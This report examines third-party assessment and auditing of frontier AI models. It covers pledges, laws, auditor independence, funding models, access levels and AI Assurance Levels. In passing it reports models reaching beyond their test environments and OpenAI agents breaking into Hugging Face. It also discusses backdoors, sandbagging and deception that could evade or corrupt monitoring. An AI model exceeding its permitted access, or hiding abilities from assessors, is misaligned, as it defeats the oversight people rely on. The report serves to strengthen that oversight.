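# Third-Party Assessment of Frontier AI Models

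## What the norm asks of developers

Third-party assessment of frontier AI models is the examination of those models, and of the companies that train them (developers), by people outside those companies. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the limit of current capability. Developers test their models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks. They also judge whether their safeguards hold. Safeguards are measures that limit harm from a model, such as training it to refuse certain requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, and monitoring how people use it. Governments, researchers and developers now accept, to varying degrees, that outsiders should examine these abilities and safeguards too. As of December 2026, that norm rests on voluntary pledges, a European code of practice and a handful of American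 state laws. Only one of those laws, in Illinois, requires a developer to hire an outside auditor.

The norm exists because a developer designs the tests, runs them, interprets the scores and decides how much to publish. It earns money when the model goes on sale and loses money when a bad result holds the model back. It also holds most of the evidence, including the test logs, the versions of the model without safeguards, and records of staff concerns before release. Careful and careless developers can publish much the same document, and an outside reader has little means of telling them apart.

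Internal evaluation is a developer's testing of its own model. Third-party assessment covers any examination of a developer's models, safeguards or safety practices by people outside the company, from a few days of trying to break a chatbot's refusals to a long review of documents. An audit is a narrower kind of assessment, in which the outsider uses non-public information to check the developer's claims and practices against stated criteria. A biologist who probes a model through its public interface has therefore carried out an assessment but not an audit. An audit's criteria often come from the developer's own safety framework, its published policy on which capabilities count as dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them.

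Outside assessors include METR, a non-profit that measures how well models carry out long tasks on their own, and Irregular, a security firm that tests models' hacking abilities. They also include the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, and Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models, an academic group that has graded developers on how much they disclose.

### What companies have promised

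At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and China's Zhipu.ai were among them. More organisations had joined by 7 February 2025, according to the UK government's official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), archived by AGORA, uses weak wording on external evaluation. Risk assessments "should also consider results from internal and external evaluations as appropriate", and the text mentions independent third-party evaluators, along with home governments, only as examples of where such results might come from. The companies also affirmed external red-teaming (structured attempts to make a model misbehave) and agreed to encourage outsiders to find and report flaws. They agreed to set their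 danger thresholds with input from "trusted actors" and to share with those actors details too sensitive to publish.

The most direct clause requires signatories to explain "how, if at all," outsiders take part in assessing a model's risks, the adequacy of the safety framework and the company's adherence to it. Auditors check adherence, so the clause seems intended to cover something like an audit. But a company could comply by answering that nobody outside takes part. The only deadline was to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France, and the text contains no penalty.

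The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that leading developers support, set out the industry's own position in its *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments*, released on 4 August 2025. The report argues that outside assessments "can complement – but do not replace – internal safety processes". It repeatedly uses the words "where appropriate", and in practice the developer judges what is appropriate. It sorts outside work into three functions (confirming internal results, testing safety claims by different methods, and adding expertise) and describes what member firms do or have considered, without prescribing anything. It expressly excludes broader auditing and checks on regulatory compliance, both of which American policy has since taken up.

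The Forum also promised a follow-up publication mapping its terms to existing standards for testing and accreditation. Neither that mapping nor a separate issue brief on third-party assessment appears to have come out. The nearest documents are the Forum's *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025), a letter to the US standards agency about a planned standard for AI testing, and its *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, which covers evaluation design in general. A developer and an assessor drawing up a contract today have to define their own vocabulary.

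The newest pledge is firmer on one point. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that each company should set up:

1. internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its makers intend) during training and deployment;
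2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find;
3. an independent external "auditor or evaluator" that assesses the controls;
4. an independent committee of the board that receives reports from everyone above.

The signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, though the White House now lists SpaceX in xAI's place. Microsoft and Amazon signed in Seoul but did not sign this accord. One of the accord's terms bars models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways. It follows a series of incidents in which models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI reached beyond their test environments.

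The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. According to the White House statement quoted in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, each company is to set up an internal team and engage an outside auditor "to monitor model safety" by 31 December 2026, and announce by then how it will put technical controls in place. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies "will aim" to have the board committee meet by the same date.

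The order of these dates is odd because an audit needs criteria, yet the auditors are due a month before the standards. The companies being audited will also write those standards. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for finishing the audits. A company that hires an auditor on New Year's Eve and receives no findings for two years will have met every published date for the audit. The accord also doesn't specify who qualifies as an auditor. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reports no enforcement mechanism, only Trump's description of the deal as "morally binding". Still, anyone can verify whether a company hired an auditor by a given day, which is not true of a promise to consider something as appropriate.

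### What codes and statutes require

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission released on 10 July 2025, is also voluntary, but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes it as a tool to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign must have qualified independent external evaluators assess their models for systemic risk, which includes help with weapons, loss of human control, large cyberattacks and mass manipulation. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), a company may go without outside evaluators only if it has shown the model to be as safe as one already assessed, or if it cannot secure evaluators after reasonable efforts.

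The definitions in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) matter more than the main duty. An evaluator counts as "independent external" only if it has "no financial, operational, or management dependence" on the company and is free from the company's control in reaching conclusions. To call a model "similarly safe", the company must have a safe reference model, generally one that was on the market before the Code came out or that has been through the full risk assessment. The company must foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm in question, and must know of no difference in design, abilities or safeguards that would materially raise the risk. The new model must also score at most negligibly higher than the reference on relevant lightweight benchmarks, though the company may disregard small gains that add no material risk.

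The company makes all these judgements itself, so whether an external evaluation happens depends on its internal one. The damage should be limited for a true frontier model, because a model that advances the state of the art will usually beat its predecessor on the benchmarks and so fail the test. The exception for a lack of evaluators should worry regulators, because the scarcer competent assessors are, the more often a company can invoke it. The Code has no penalty of its own, but under the AI Act a company that breaches the rules for general-purpose models risks a fine of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

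In the United States, California, New York and Illinois have passed nearly identical laws, with one large difference. They place the heaviest duties on "large frontier developers", companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, together with their affiliates, took in more than $500 million in the previous year. All three laws address catastrophic risk, which they define as a material risk of contributing to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of a specified kind.

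California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, does not require audits. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework that describes how they use third parties, which Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls a "self-described policy commitment". New York took the same approach. The current text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires large developers to describe how they handle "using third parties to assess the potential for catastrophic risks", and to summarise at each release how far outside evaluators were involved. Legislators amended the act after it passed, and enforcement will not begin until January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

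A duty to describe can also bind a developer to do what it describes. New York can penalise a developer that fails to follow its own framework, so a promise of outside testing becomes enforceable once it is published in that framework. The drawback is that a cautious lawyer will advise promising little.

Illinois went further in July 2026 with the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), under which a large developer "shall annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit of compliance". The duty starts on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. The auditor reports on whether the developer has substantially complied, explains any material deviation and assesses internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy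 to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. A developer that skips the audit faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for each later violation. For a company just over the revenue threshold, the first penalty is at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue.

Illinois auditors will check whether the developer complied with the statute by publishing a framework, following it, issuing its reports and avoiding misleading statements. The statute does not require them to test a model. On a plain reading, an auditor could give a clean report on a model that no outsider had ever examined, as long as the framework never promised such an examination. Older summaries of the state laws can be out of date. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) still lists a threshold of 100 people and a test based on computing costs for New York, but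 the amended text contains neither.

California has since begun to regulate the auditors. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports that two laws Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 create a framework for independent verification organisations and a state registry. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), SB 813 sets criteria for designating the organisations, while AB 1405 requires a registry by 1 January 2029 and bars unregistered people from carrying out covered audits from that date. These laws govern who may audit and how, and leave the duty to commission an audit to other laws, although the headline of CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* suggests a duty on developers. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both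 bills, arguing that a Californian regime would fragment standards still under development elsewhere. OpenAI supported them. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* reports that Virginia legislators have ordered a study of how to license auditors.

| Text | Who | Duty concerning outsiders | By when | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | 16 companies at signing, more since | Consider outside results "as appropriate"; explain outsiders' role, "if at all" | Safety framework by the summit in France | None |
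| White House Accord | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX (xAI) | Hire an external auditor | 31 December 2026; no date for finishing the audit | None |
| EU Code of Practice | Companies that sign | Have independent external evaluators assess models, with two exceptions | As part of a model's risk assessment | None in the Code; fines under the AI Act |
| California SB 53 | Large frontier developers | Describe use of third parties | In force since 1 January 2026 | Up to $1 million |
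| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Describe use of third parties; summarise their role at each release | 1 January 2027 | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Commission an independent compliance audit every year | 1 January 2028, or 90 days after qualifying if later | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |

### Why outsiders, and why not

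The main argument for the norm, made in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), is that publishing more would help but cannot be enough, because many details that bear on safety and security are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. For example, a full account of how a filter catches requests about nerve agents would also show people how to evade it. An outsider under a duty of confidence can read the account, test it and report whether the developer's public claim holds. The paper therefore defines frontier AI auditing as verification based on "deep, secure access to non-public information", and proposes AI Assurance Levels, a four-step scale of how much confidence an audit can support.

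Duball relays a New York Times report that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about its models' cybersecurity months before those models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Reporters had seen the evidence in company emails. An auditor with access to internal records and staff might have found this earlier, but only if the audit's terms covered how the company handles internal warnings.

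Sceptics can object that the public must now trust the assessor instead of the developer, because it cannot see the confidential evidence. In Illinois, it will also read a report that the developer has redacted. The usual reply is that an assessor has a reputation to lose. The Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for such audits, compares AI auditors to accounting firms and recalls that Arthur Andersen collapsed after signing off on Enron's books. But Andersen's reputation did not stop it from approving those books. Concern for its reputation restrains an assessor only if its mistakes become public and lose it business, and AI auditing has no long record of either. Trusting the assessor is still better than trusting the developer where the assessor gains less from a favourable result, and how much less depends on who pays for the assessment.

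The main reservation is about competence. Internal teams know their systems far better than outsiders do, and the Frontier Model Forum warns that few outside organisations can do rigorous and secure work. It adds that there are still few people with both the skill to draw out a model's abilities and deep knowledge of a risk such as biosecurity. Trump made a similar point when he signed the accord, telling reporters that it is very hard to have somebody come in and get into such complex models. Latham & Watkins expect few candidates for the Illinois audits. Financial auditors may lack expertise in AI safety, and safety researchers may lack audit experience or institutional independence.

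However, developers who know the system well still have an interest in the result, and insiders make mistakes that outsiders catch. The Forum's own report acknowledges that when outsiders repeat a developer's tests, they often find errors in how the developer ran them, or find that small changes in wording alter the model's answers. The report gives no figures, but a body that developers support has little reason to exaggerate the point. The shortage of assessors is real, and it may ease once the law creates steady demand for them. Illinois gave the market about eighteen months, while the accord's December dates gave the companies four weeks.

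The shortage of competent people is a reason to phase in a duty to let outsiders check the developer's work, as Illinois has done, but it does little to justify letting the developer decide whether anyone checks at all. It would be a decisive objection to a proposal to hand all testing to outsiders, which none of these texts contains.

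## Choosing and paying the assessor

In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety evaluation of frontier AI. METR had between 21 and 50 staff, and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had 15 to 20. The UK's AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year in funding.

A developer choosing an assessor has little guidance. At a workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), Lama Ahmad, then OpenAI's red-teaming lead, said there was no clear framework showing which outside evaluators are trustworthy, and in what areas. California's registry of auditors might help, but it isn't due until 2029.

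### Who is competent

A thorough audit needs several kinds of expert who seldom work in the same place. Testing a model requires machine-learning engineers who know how to draw out its abilities, because a dangerous model can look harmless when prompted badly. Judging its answers about pathogens requires a biologist who can keep the test material secret, since a good set of questions and answers may itself be hazardous. Assessing security requires people who break into systems professionally. Conventional security auditing is a mature trade, but outsiders have done far less work on threats peculiar to AI, such as the theft of a model's weights (the numbers produced by training, which a thief could use to run the model).

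Reviewing a company's governance means reading board minutes, interviewing staff and checking whether managers followed their own release procedure. Lawyers and accountants do this routinely, but it is the least practised part of AI assessment. *Frontier AI Auditing* says there was no known explicit outside assessment of a frontier developer's safety culture.

One proposal is to have a lead assessor with subcontractors. The lead agrees the scope, coordinates the specialists and is responsible for the whole audit's conclusions. A large accounting firm could lead and bring in one group to test the model and another to judge the biology. Under the Illinois audit law, Latham & Watkins explain, an auditor must show competence that includes experience "employing or contracting with" people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety, so a firm can hire people with the expertise it lacks.

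The lead assessor could become a front for a subcontractor who does the real work and is accountable to nobody. Having the lead personally sign the findings helps, and research on financial audits links signed findings to better results. Illinois requires the lead auditor to sign. The lead should also see the results of any security tests the developer commissioned separately, because otherwise the assessor and the testers may each assume the other has covered a given threat.

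Buyers still need a way to tell good firms from bad ones. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends an accreditation programme for individuals and organisations. Individuals would first qualify in AI systems, audit method and ethics, then add endorsements in specialities such as biosecurity or capability testing. Organisations would earn accreditation through their qualified staff and quality control. People without credentials could still do narrow technical jobs, which would open the work to university researchers, a large group with many of the right skills.

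The paper also calls for an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created after the Enron scandal to oversee financial auditors in the United States. The AI version would be a non-profit, so that it could pay more than the civil service does, but a government would approve its standards. It could have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access, and it could fine auditors or withdraw their accreditation. To keep it independent of the industry, many of its board members would come from outside both AI and auditing, and several governments would have the power to appoint and remove them.

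The American precedent is only mildly encouraging. Two decades after Enron, PCAOB inspectors have repeatedly complained of box-ticking and lax attention to detail among the auditors they oversee, but without the inspections investors would know less about the problem. An AI equivalent would need legislation, which is very unlikely to pass before the White House Accord's deadline for hiring auditors. A company hiring now has to find out for itself which people will do the work, what they have published, and whether their past reports give enough detail for someone else to repeat the tests.

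### Government institutes or private assessors

A government institute doesn't depend on developers' fees. It can draw on classified knowledge of weapons and foreign hackers, and it has an authority that a non-profit with twenty staff lacks. Even *Frontier AI Auditing*, which favours private auditors, accepts that audits at its highest assurance level would probably need government involvement.

The paper recommends private auditors, both for-profit and non-profit, under public oversight, because governments struggle to match the salaries that AI specialists can command and their agencies grow slowly. A government might also use an audit to punish a company it dislikes, which is harder if many separate bodies do the auditing.

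The paper's own example of the Boeing 737 MAX complicates its argument. The US Federal Aviation Administration had delegated so much of its work that Boeing itself certified 96 percent of the plane's parts. Two crashes then killed 346 people. In internal surveys, 39 percent of the Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the regulator's interests reported undue pressure from management. The paper treats the case partly as evidence that governments can't retain experts. But a regulator without experts can't supervise private auditors either, so a government that delegates audits must still employ people who understand them.

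A proposal in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* would have the US Defense Department designate federally funded research and development centres as assessors. The government pays for these centres, and outside organisations run them. The proposal responds to Executive Order 14409, which provides for classified benchmarking of frontier models and for "trusted partners", a title without established criteria. It also warns against letting one body both write the standards and verify compliance, because nobody with the necessary expertise would then be able to catch that body's errors.

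Government institutes have the clearest advantage in assessing risks from weapons and state-backed hacking, where much of the relevant knowledge is secret. Their advantage is smaller in checking whether a company followed its own procedures. Accountants and lawyers can learn to do that work, and someone will have to do it every year for every large developer.

### Who is independent

In *Schellman CEO*, an opinion article in Fortune, Desai (2026) called the White House Accord's failure to specify auditors' qualifications a critical gap. The accord also doesn't define independence or explain how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could keep the same promise with audits of very different rigour, and one might even hire the firm that helped design the controls under review. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assessments and would probably gain business from stricter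 rules on qualification, but the criticism is accurate.

Illinois has a more definite law, which bars an auditor if the auditor or the developer has a financial interest in the other, and forbids any payment that depends on the result. The audit report must disclose the conflicts of interest of anyone who worked on it. The developer still chooses the auditor and may pay it.

*Frontier AI Auditing* asks for more:

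- **Disclosure.** Auditors declare their financial ties to developers, ideally in a public register. A lead auditor holds no shares directly in the company under audit, and everyone else on the team declares theirs.
- **Standard terms.** Every engagement starts from the same minimum conditions on access, independence and reporting, so that a developer can't shop around for the firm that will accept the weakest ones.
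- **Cooling-off periods.** People who move between a developer and an auditor, in either direction, wait before working on that developer's audits.
- **Limits on dependence.** No single client supplies a large share of an auditor's income, and auditors keep consulting strictly apart from auditing.

These rules would exclude many of the people who know the most about frontier AI, because they often hold shares in the developers, and shares in a private company are hard to sell at short notice. As a compromise, the paper proposes letting recent employees work as subcontractors on a narrow technical task while someone else leads. That seems reasonable for a biology test, but less so for a review of the managers the person reported to last year.

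Standard terms would change current practice the most. Developers and assessors now negotiate each contract privately, and the public sometimes never learns who did the assessment. Google DeepMind, for example, often mentions outside assessors without naming them. Under standard terms, a developer could still pick the most lenient of the firms that accepted them. To prevent that, someone other than the developer would have to choose the assessor.

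Assessors have begun to write their own rules. Eight organisations, including METR, the research institute RAND and AVERI, founded the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025. AVERI is a non-profit that campaigns for outside audits, founded by Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher and lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing* (Fortune, 2026). The Forum's first standard, AEF-1, requires assessors to disclose potential conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on the developer. It also covers who did the evaluation, its scope, the limits on access and any constraints on publication. *Frontier AI Auditing* cites the standard for two further principles: pay must not depend on the findings, and assessors must be free to choose their own methods instead of confirming the company's.

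Buyers can copy AEF-1 into their contracts, and readers can check reports against it. But the Forum can only recommend AEF-1, and its members are writing rules for their own industry. And disclosing an assessor's dependence on a client does not remove it.

### What happens when the developer pays

Under the auditee-pays model, the company being assessed pays the assessor. Financial auditing works this way, and its history is the main argument against using the model for AI. Enron paid Arthur Andersen about $25 million for its audit and $27 million for consulting. Andersen was therefore checking work it had helped design, and it would have lost both fees if it had displeased Enron. Andersen's internal incentives also favoured keeping clients satisfied.

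Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in 2020 after €1.9 billion on its books turned out to be missing. *Frontier AI Auditing* draws the lesson that an auditor which relies on a few large clients comes under pressure to keep them. It adds that audits have a weak record of catching deliberate fraud. An AI auditor should therefore either state that its work doesn't rule out deception or charge for the extra work of looking for it, which requires much deeper access.

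Many audit findings are matters of judgement, such as whether a safeguard is "adequate" or a deviation "material". Even an honest auditor who hopes for next year's contract has a reason to settle doubtful cases in the client's favour, and a ban on payment by results doesn't remove that reason. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) reports that research on financial auditing has found that such incentives systematically bias findings in management's favour.

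A paying client also influences what assessors examine. Apollo Research wants outsiders to examine how a model behaves during training, when signs of deception may appear and then vanish before release. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), Apollo doubts that developers would buy this as a debugging service. Developers' own engineers are better placed to investigate the faults they already look for, and developers have the least reason to examine the cases that need an outsider. Apollo hopes to do such assessments itself, so it has an interest in persuading people that they are necessary. Its reasoning still suggests that a voluntary market will provide too few of the most useful audits.

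The auditee-pays model persists because the developer has the money, the deadline and control of the evidence, while nobody else has a duty to pay. Illinois and the White House Accord both make the developer responsible for hiring the auditor. There is also little evidence on how well the alternatives work, and *Frontier AI Auditing* declines to recommend one. But it urged progress away from the auditee-pays model by the end of 2026, before the market grew much larger. That date is now weeks away, and the newest American commitments have entrenched the model.

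### What an audit costs

The paper gives rough prices, which it describes as very uncertain. An audit at AAL-1, the lowest of its four assurance levels, might cost $300,000 to $600,000 and take a few weeks to a few months. One at AAL-2 takes several months and might cost $1 million or more. The two highest levels could cost several million dollars a year.

If each of the six companies in the White House Accord commissioned one AAL-2 audit a year, they would spend at least $6 million in total. That is trivial for these companies but a large sum for an assessor. An assessor with a yearly income of $3 million would get a third of it from one such client. Other professions often consider a client a threat to a firm's independence once it provides 10 or 15 percent of the firm's fees.

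| Hypothetical assessor | Yearly income | Share from one client |
|---|---|---|
| One AAL-1 client at $300,000 to $600,000, plus other work | $3 million | 10 to 20 percent |
| One AAL-2 client at $1 million, plus other work | $3 million | 33 percent |
| All six developers at AAL-2, no other work | $6 million | 17 percent |
| One AAL-2 client at $1 million, plus other work | $10 million | 10 percent |

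There are too few frontier developers for an auditor to rely on their fees alone and stay within the usual limits on income from a single client. Even if an auditor worked for all six companies and no one else, at least one of them would provide more than 15 percent of its fees. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that AI may need a higher threshold, or that auditors could take on other kinds of client. The second option is safer for independence, but it favours large accounting and security firms over the small specialists who know the models best.

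### Who else could pay

Donors already pay for much of the work. METR raised around $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, nearly twelve times the yearly cost in the illustration, though the money must also cover its research. Donations remove the commercial tie to the developer, but Koivula and Tlaie consider them too unpredictable and too small to support a whole profession. It would also be strange for charities to keep paying a routine compliance cost for some of the world's richest companies.

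Koivula and Tlaie propose a pooled fund instead. Each leading developer would contribute a share of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, perhaps 0.05 percent, and the fund would choose and pay the assessors. At mid-2025 spending levels of $19 billion to $100 billion, each top company would contribute roughly $10 million to $50 million. An independent non-profit would run the fund, partly to avoid the antitrust problems that arise when competitors pool money. It would set minimum qualifications, rotate assessors after a fixed period and give them a protected channel for reporting interference.

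By the cost estimates above, the rate is generous, since a tenth of it would pay for a $1 million audit even at the company that spends least. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, which the developers support, to start the fund. The weakness is that contributions are voluntary, so a developer that disliked its auditor could stop contributing. Brundage has suggested both pooled funding and a simpler rule, quoted by MINT Research, that "auditees can pay but not select". That rule addresses the worst feature of the Enron arrangement without needing a new source of money, though somebody trustworthy must still choose the auditor.

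A government could make the levy compulsory and let a regulator distribute it. Illinois will charge large developers a proportionate fee to cover the cost of administering its law, and extending such a fee to pay for audits would be a modest legal step. It would also stop a developer from withdrawing its money in protest. But the assessor would depend on the regulator, which is a problem if the regulator is under political pressure to find fault with developers or to clear them.

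Insurers have the best commercial motive to pay for accurate assessments, because they lose money when they underestimate a risk. *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore describes them as natural funders. But their motive covers only the losses they have agreed to insure, and some have begun to exclude harm from AI altogether. The paper also predicts that insurance will suit the everyday risks of using AI better than the deeply uncertain risks of building frontier models. Koivula and Tlaie add that insurers can do little about worldwide, systemic risks unless the law makes clear who is liable. A compulsory levy looks like a more dependable way to fund assessments of catastrophic risks.

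### What assessors accept from developers

METR states that it has taken no funding from AI companies. It also refuses donations made by employees of frontier developers or at their direction. A small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. It uses "significant free tokens", meaning developers let it run their models without charge, for evaluations and its own research and engineering. AVERI follows a similar policy. MINT Research reports that it refuses cash from frontier developers and their executives but accepts free credits from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab. It took no payment for a test of one of Google's Gemini models in the summer of 2026.

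Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI and tests models, gets most of its money from grants and donations, but *Our funding* says it also receives money from large AI companies such as Google. Apollo Research doesn't appear to have published a policy on payment. A buyer should ask for one, and a reader of its reports should look for a disclosure of payment.

Free access creates a smaller conflict of interest than a fee, because an assessor can't pay salaries with it. But access still has value, particularly when the assessor uses it for other research, and the developer can withdraw it. An assessor that refuses money can also still accept limits on what it publishes. METR took no payment for its inquiry into how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, but MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) reports that METR gave OpenAI the right to redact the report. The investigators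 stated that OpenAI had cut nothing important to their conclusions. Whoever pays, an assessor without a legal right of access needs the developer's cooperation to examine the next model, so it has a reason to avoid offending the developer.

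## Agreeing scope and access

The developer holds the model and the documents, so the contract that sets an assessor's access also limits what the assessor can conclude. The two sides should first agree on the claim to be checked, then work out what evidence is needed to check it. For example, to test the claim that a model couldn't help anyone build a nerve agent, rather than just that it wouldn't, the assessor needs a version of the model that doesn't refuse.

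### What a developer can share

Black-box access lets an assessor send the model inputs and read its outputs. This is enough to show that a model will do a particular dangerous task, or that a known trick gets past its safeguards, but it is a poor basis for concluding that the model can't do something. If a model gives a usable answer to a dangerous question once in 1,000 tries, an assessor who asks 100 times has a 90 percent chance of never seeing it. The assessor would need about 3,000 tries for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once.

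Grey-box access adds a partial view of the internals, such as the probability the model assigns to each possible next word. An assessor can use these probabilities to calculate how likely a particular answer is without waiting for the model to produce it. The developer may also let the assessor fine-tune the model, which means training it further on the assessor's own data. If a little extra training brings out a dangerous ability, the model probably had it already, so fine-tuning is a better test of claims about the most a model can do.

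White-box access lets the assessor see and alter all the model's internals, including its weights. This helps the assessor check claims that a model has no hidden behaviour, such as a backdoor (a response that only a secret trigger sets off) or sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). According to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026), no outside evaluator had yet tried white-box methods on a closed commercial model. The evidence for these methods comes from models whose weights anyone can download.

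People use labels such as "black-box" and "grey-box" inconsistently. *Frontier AI Auditing* includes the raw scores behind next-word probabilities in black-box access, its lowest level, while Charnock and colleagues count them as grey-box. A contract should therefore name each item the assessor can access.

Developers can also supply a "helpful-only" model, which they haven't trained to refuse harmful requests, and switch off the filters around it. An assessor can then find out how much a safety claim depends on these safeguards. If the helpful-only model fails at the dangerous task, the claim holds even when someone breaks the safeguards. If it succeeds, the claim depends entirely on the safeguards, and the assessor should test them next.

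Reasoning traces, the text a model produces while working towards an answer, help assessors check whether low scores reflect a lack of ability. A wrong answer looks the same whether the model lacked the ability or held back, but the trace may show which it was.

Internal documents let an assessor compare a developer's public claims with what its staff know. Anthropic gave METR a private version of its August 2026 risk report, along with other unpublished data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. A reader with only the public report would have had little basis to challenge Anthropic on that point.

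Staff interviews test whether people follow the written procedure. For example, an assessor can ask whether staff felt free to leave a box on the release checklist blank, which a completed checklist doesn't show. Records of computing use help the assessor check the company's claim that it has disclosed all its large training runs and internal systems. Accounting for all of a company's computing is technically hard, so in shorter audits the assessor will probably have to take this claim on trust.

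Access is of little use unless assessors have enough time to use it. The EU Code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations, but the outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. In a week, an assessor can run existing tests but can seldom design new ones or fix those that break. Longer access also has a drawback, because the developer may change the model so much before release that the released model is no longer the one the assessor tested.

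### The four AI Assurance Levels

*Frontier AI Auditing* links auditors' access to the confidence an audit can support. Each of its AI Assurance Levels includes the access provided at the levels below it.

| Level | Duration | Access | Example conclusion | What it cannot detect | Readiness, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions of a model, with filters on or off; reasoning traces; a few internal documents | Three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks | Abilities that take skill to draw out; gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment | Achievable, with early pilots done |
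| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access to key systems; samples of training and test logs; computing records; safety documents; interviews across departments | The auditor reproduced the company's own capability tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample; hidden training runs; long-running concealment; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
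| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; training data; continuous monitoring; authority to examine anything | Computing records confirm that there were no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself; collusion between several parties; tampered hardware supplies | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 with heavy investment |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs; hardware checks; surprise inspections; several independent audit teams | Hardware checks and logs confirm that the company kept to agreed limits on dangerous fine-tuning, even allowing for attempts to evade them | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 with heavy investment |

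The paper recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. At both levels, the auditor assumes that the company isn't lying. An AAL-2 audit can catch sloppiness, or a company that reports only its best test results, but it provides little assurance against deliberate deception.

No published assessment appears to call itself an AAL-2 audit. The paper counts METR's 2025 review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first at AAL-1. For that review, METR received unredacted internal material, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage explained that AVERI, the non-profit that campaigns for outside audits, had plans for pilot audits when it started. It doesn't seem to have published any results.

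The closest thing to an AAL-2 audit is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks on the assessment and interviewed roughly 15 employees. The team also studied staff surveys, staffing data, training compute and the internal performance of released and unreleased models, though it didn't have unrestricted access to the unreleased ones. The duration, documents and interviews fit AAL-2, but the scope is too narrow because METR looked only at whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. An AAL-2 audit should also cover the company's safety practices more broadly.

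### How a correct finding can mislead

An audit can be accurate about what it examined and still mislead readers about the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls this an abstraction error and describes four forms of it.

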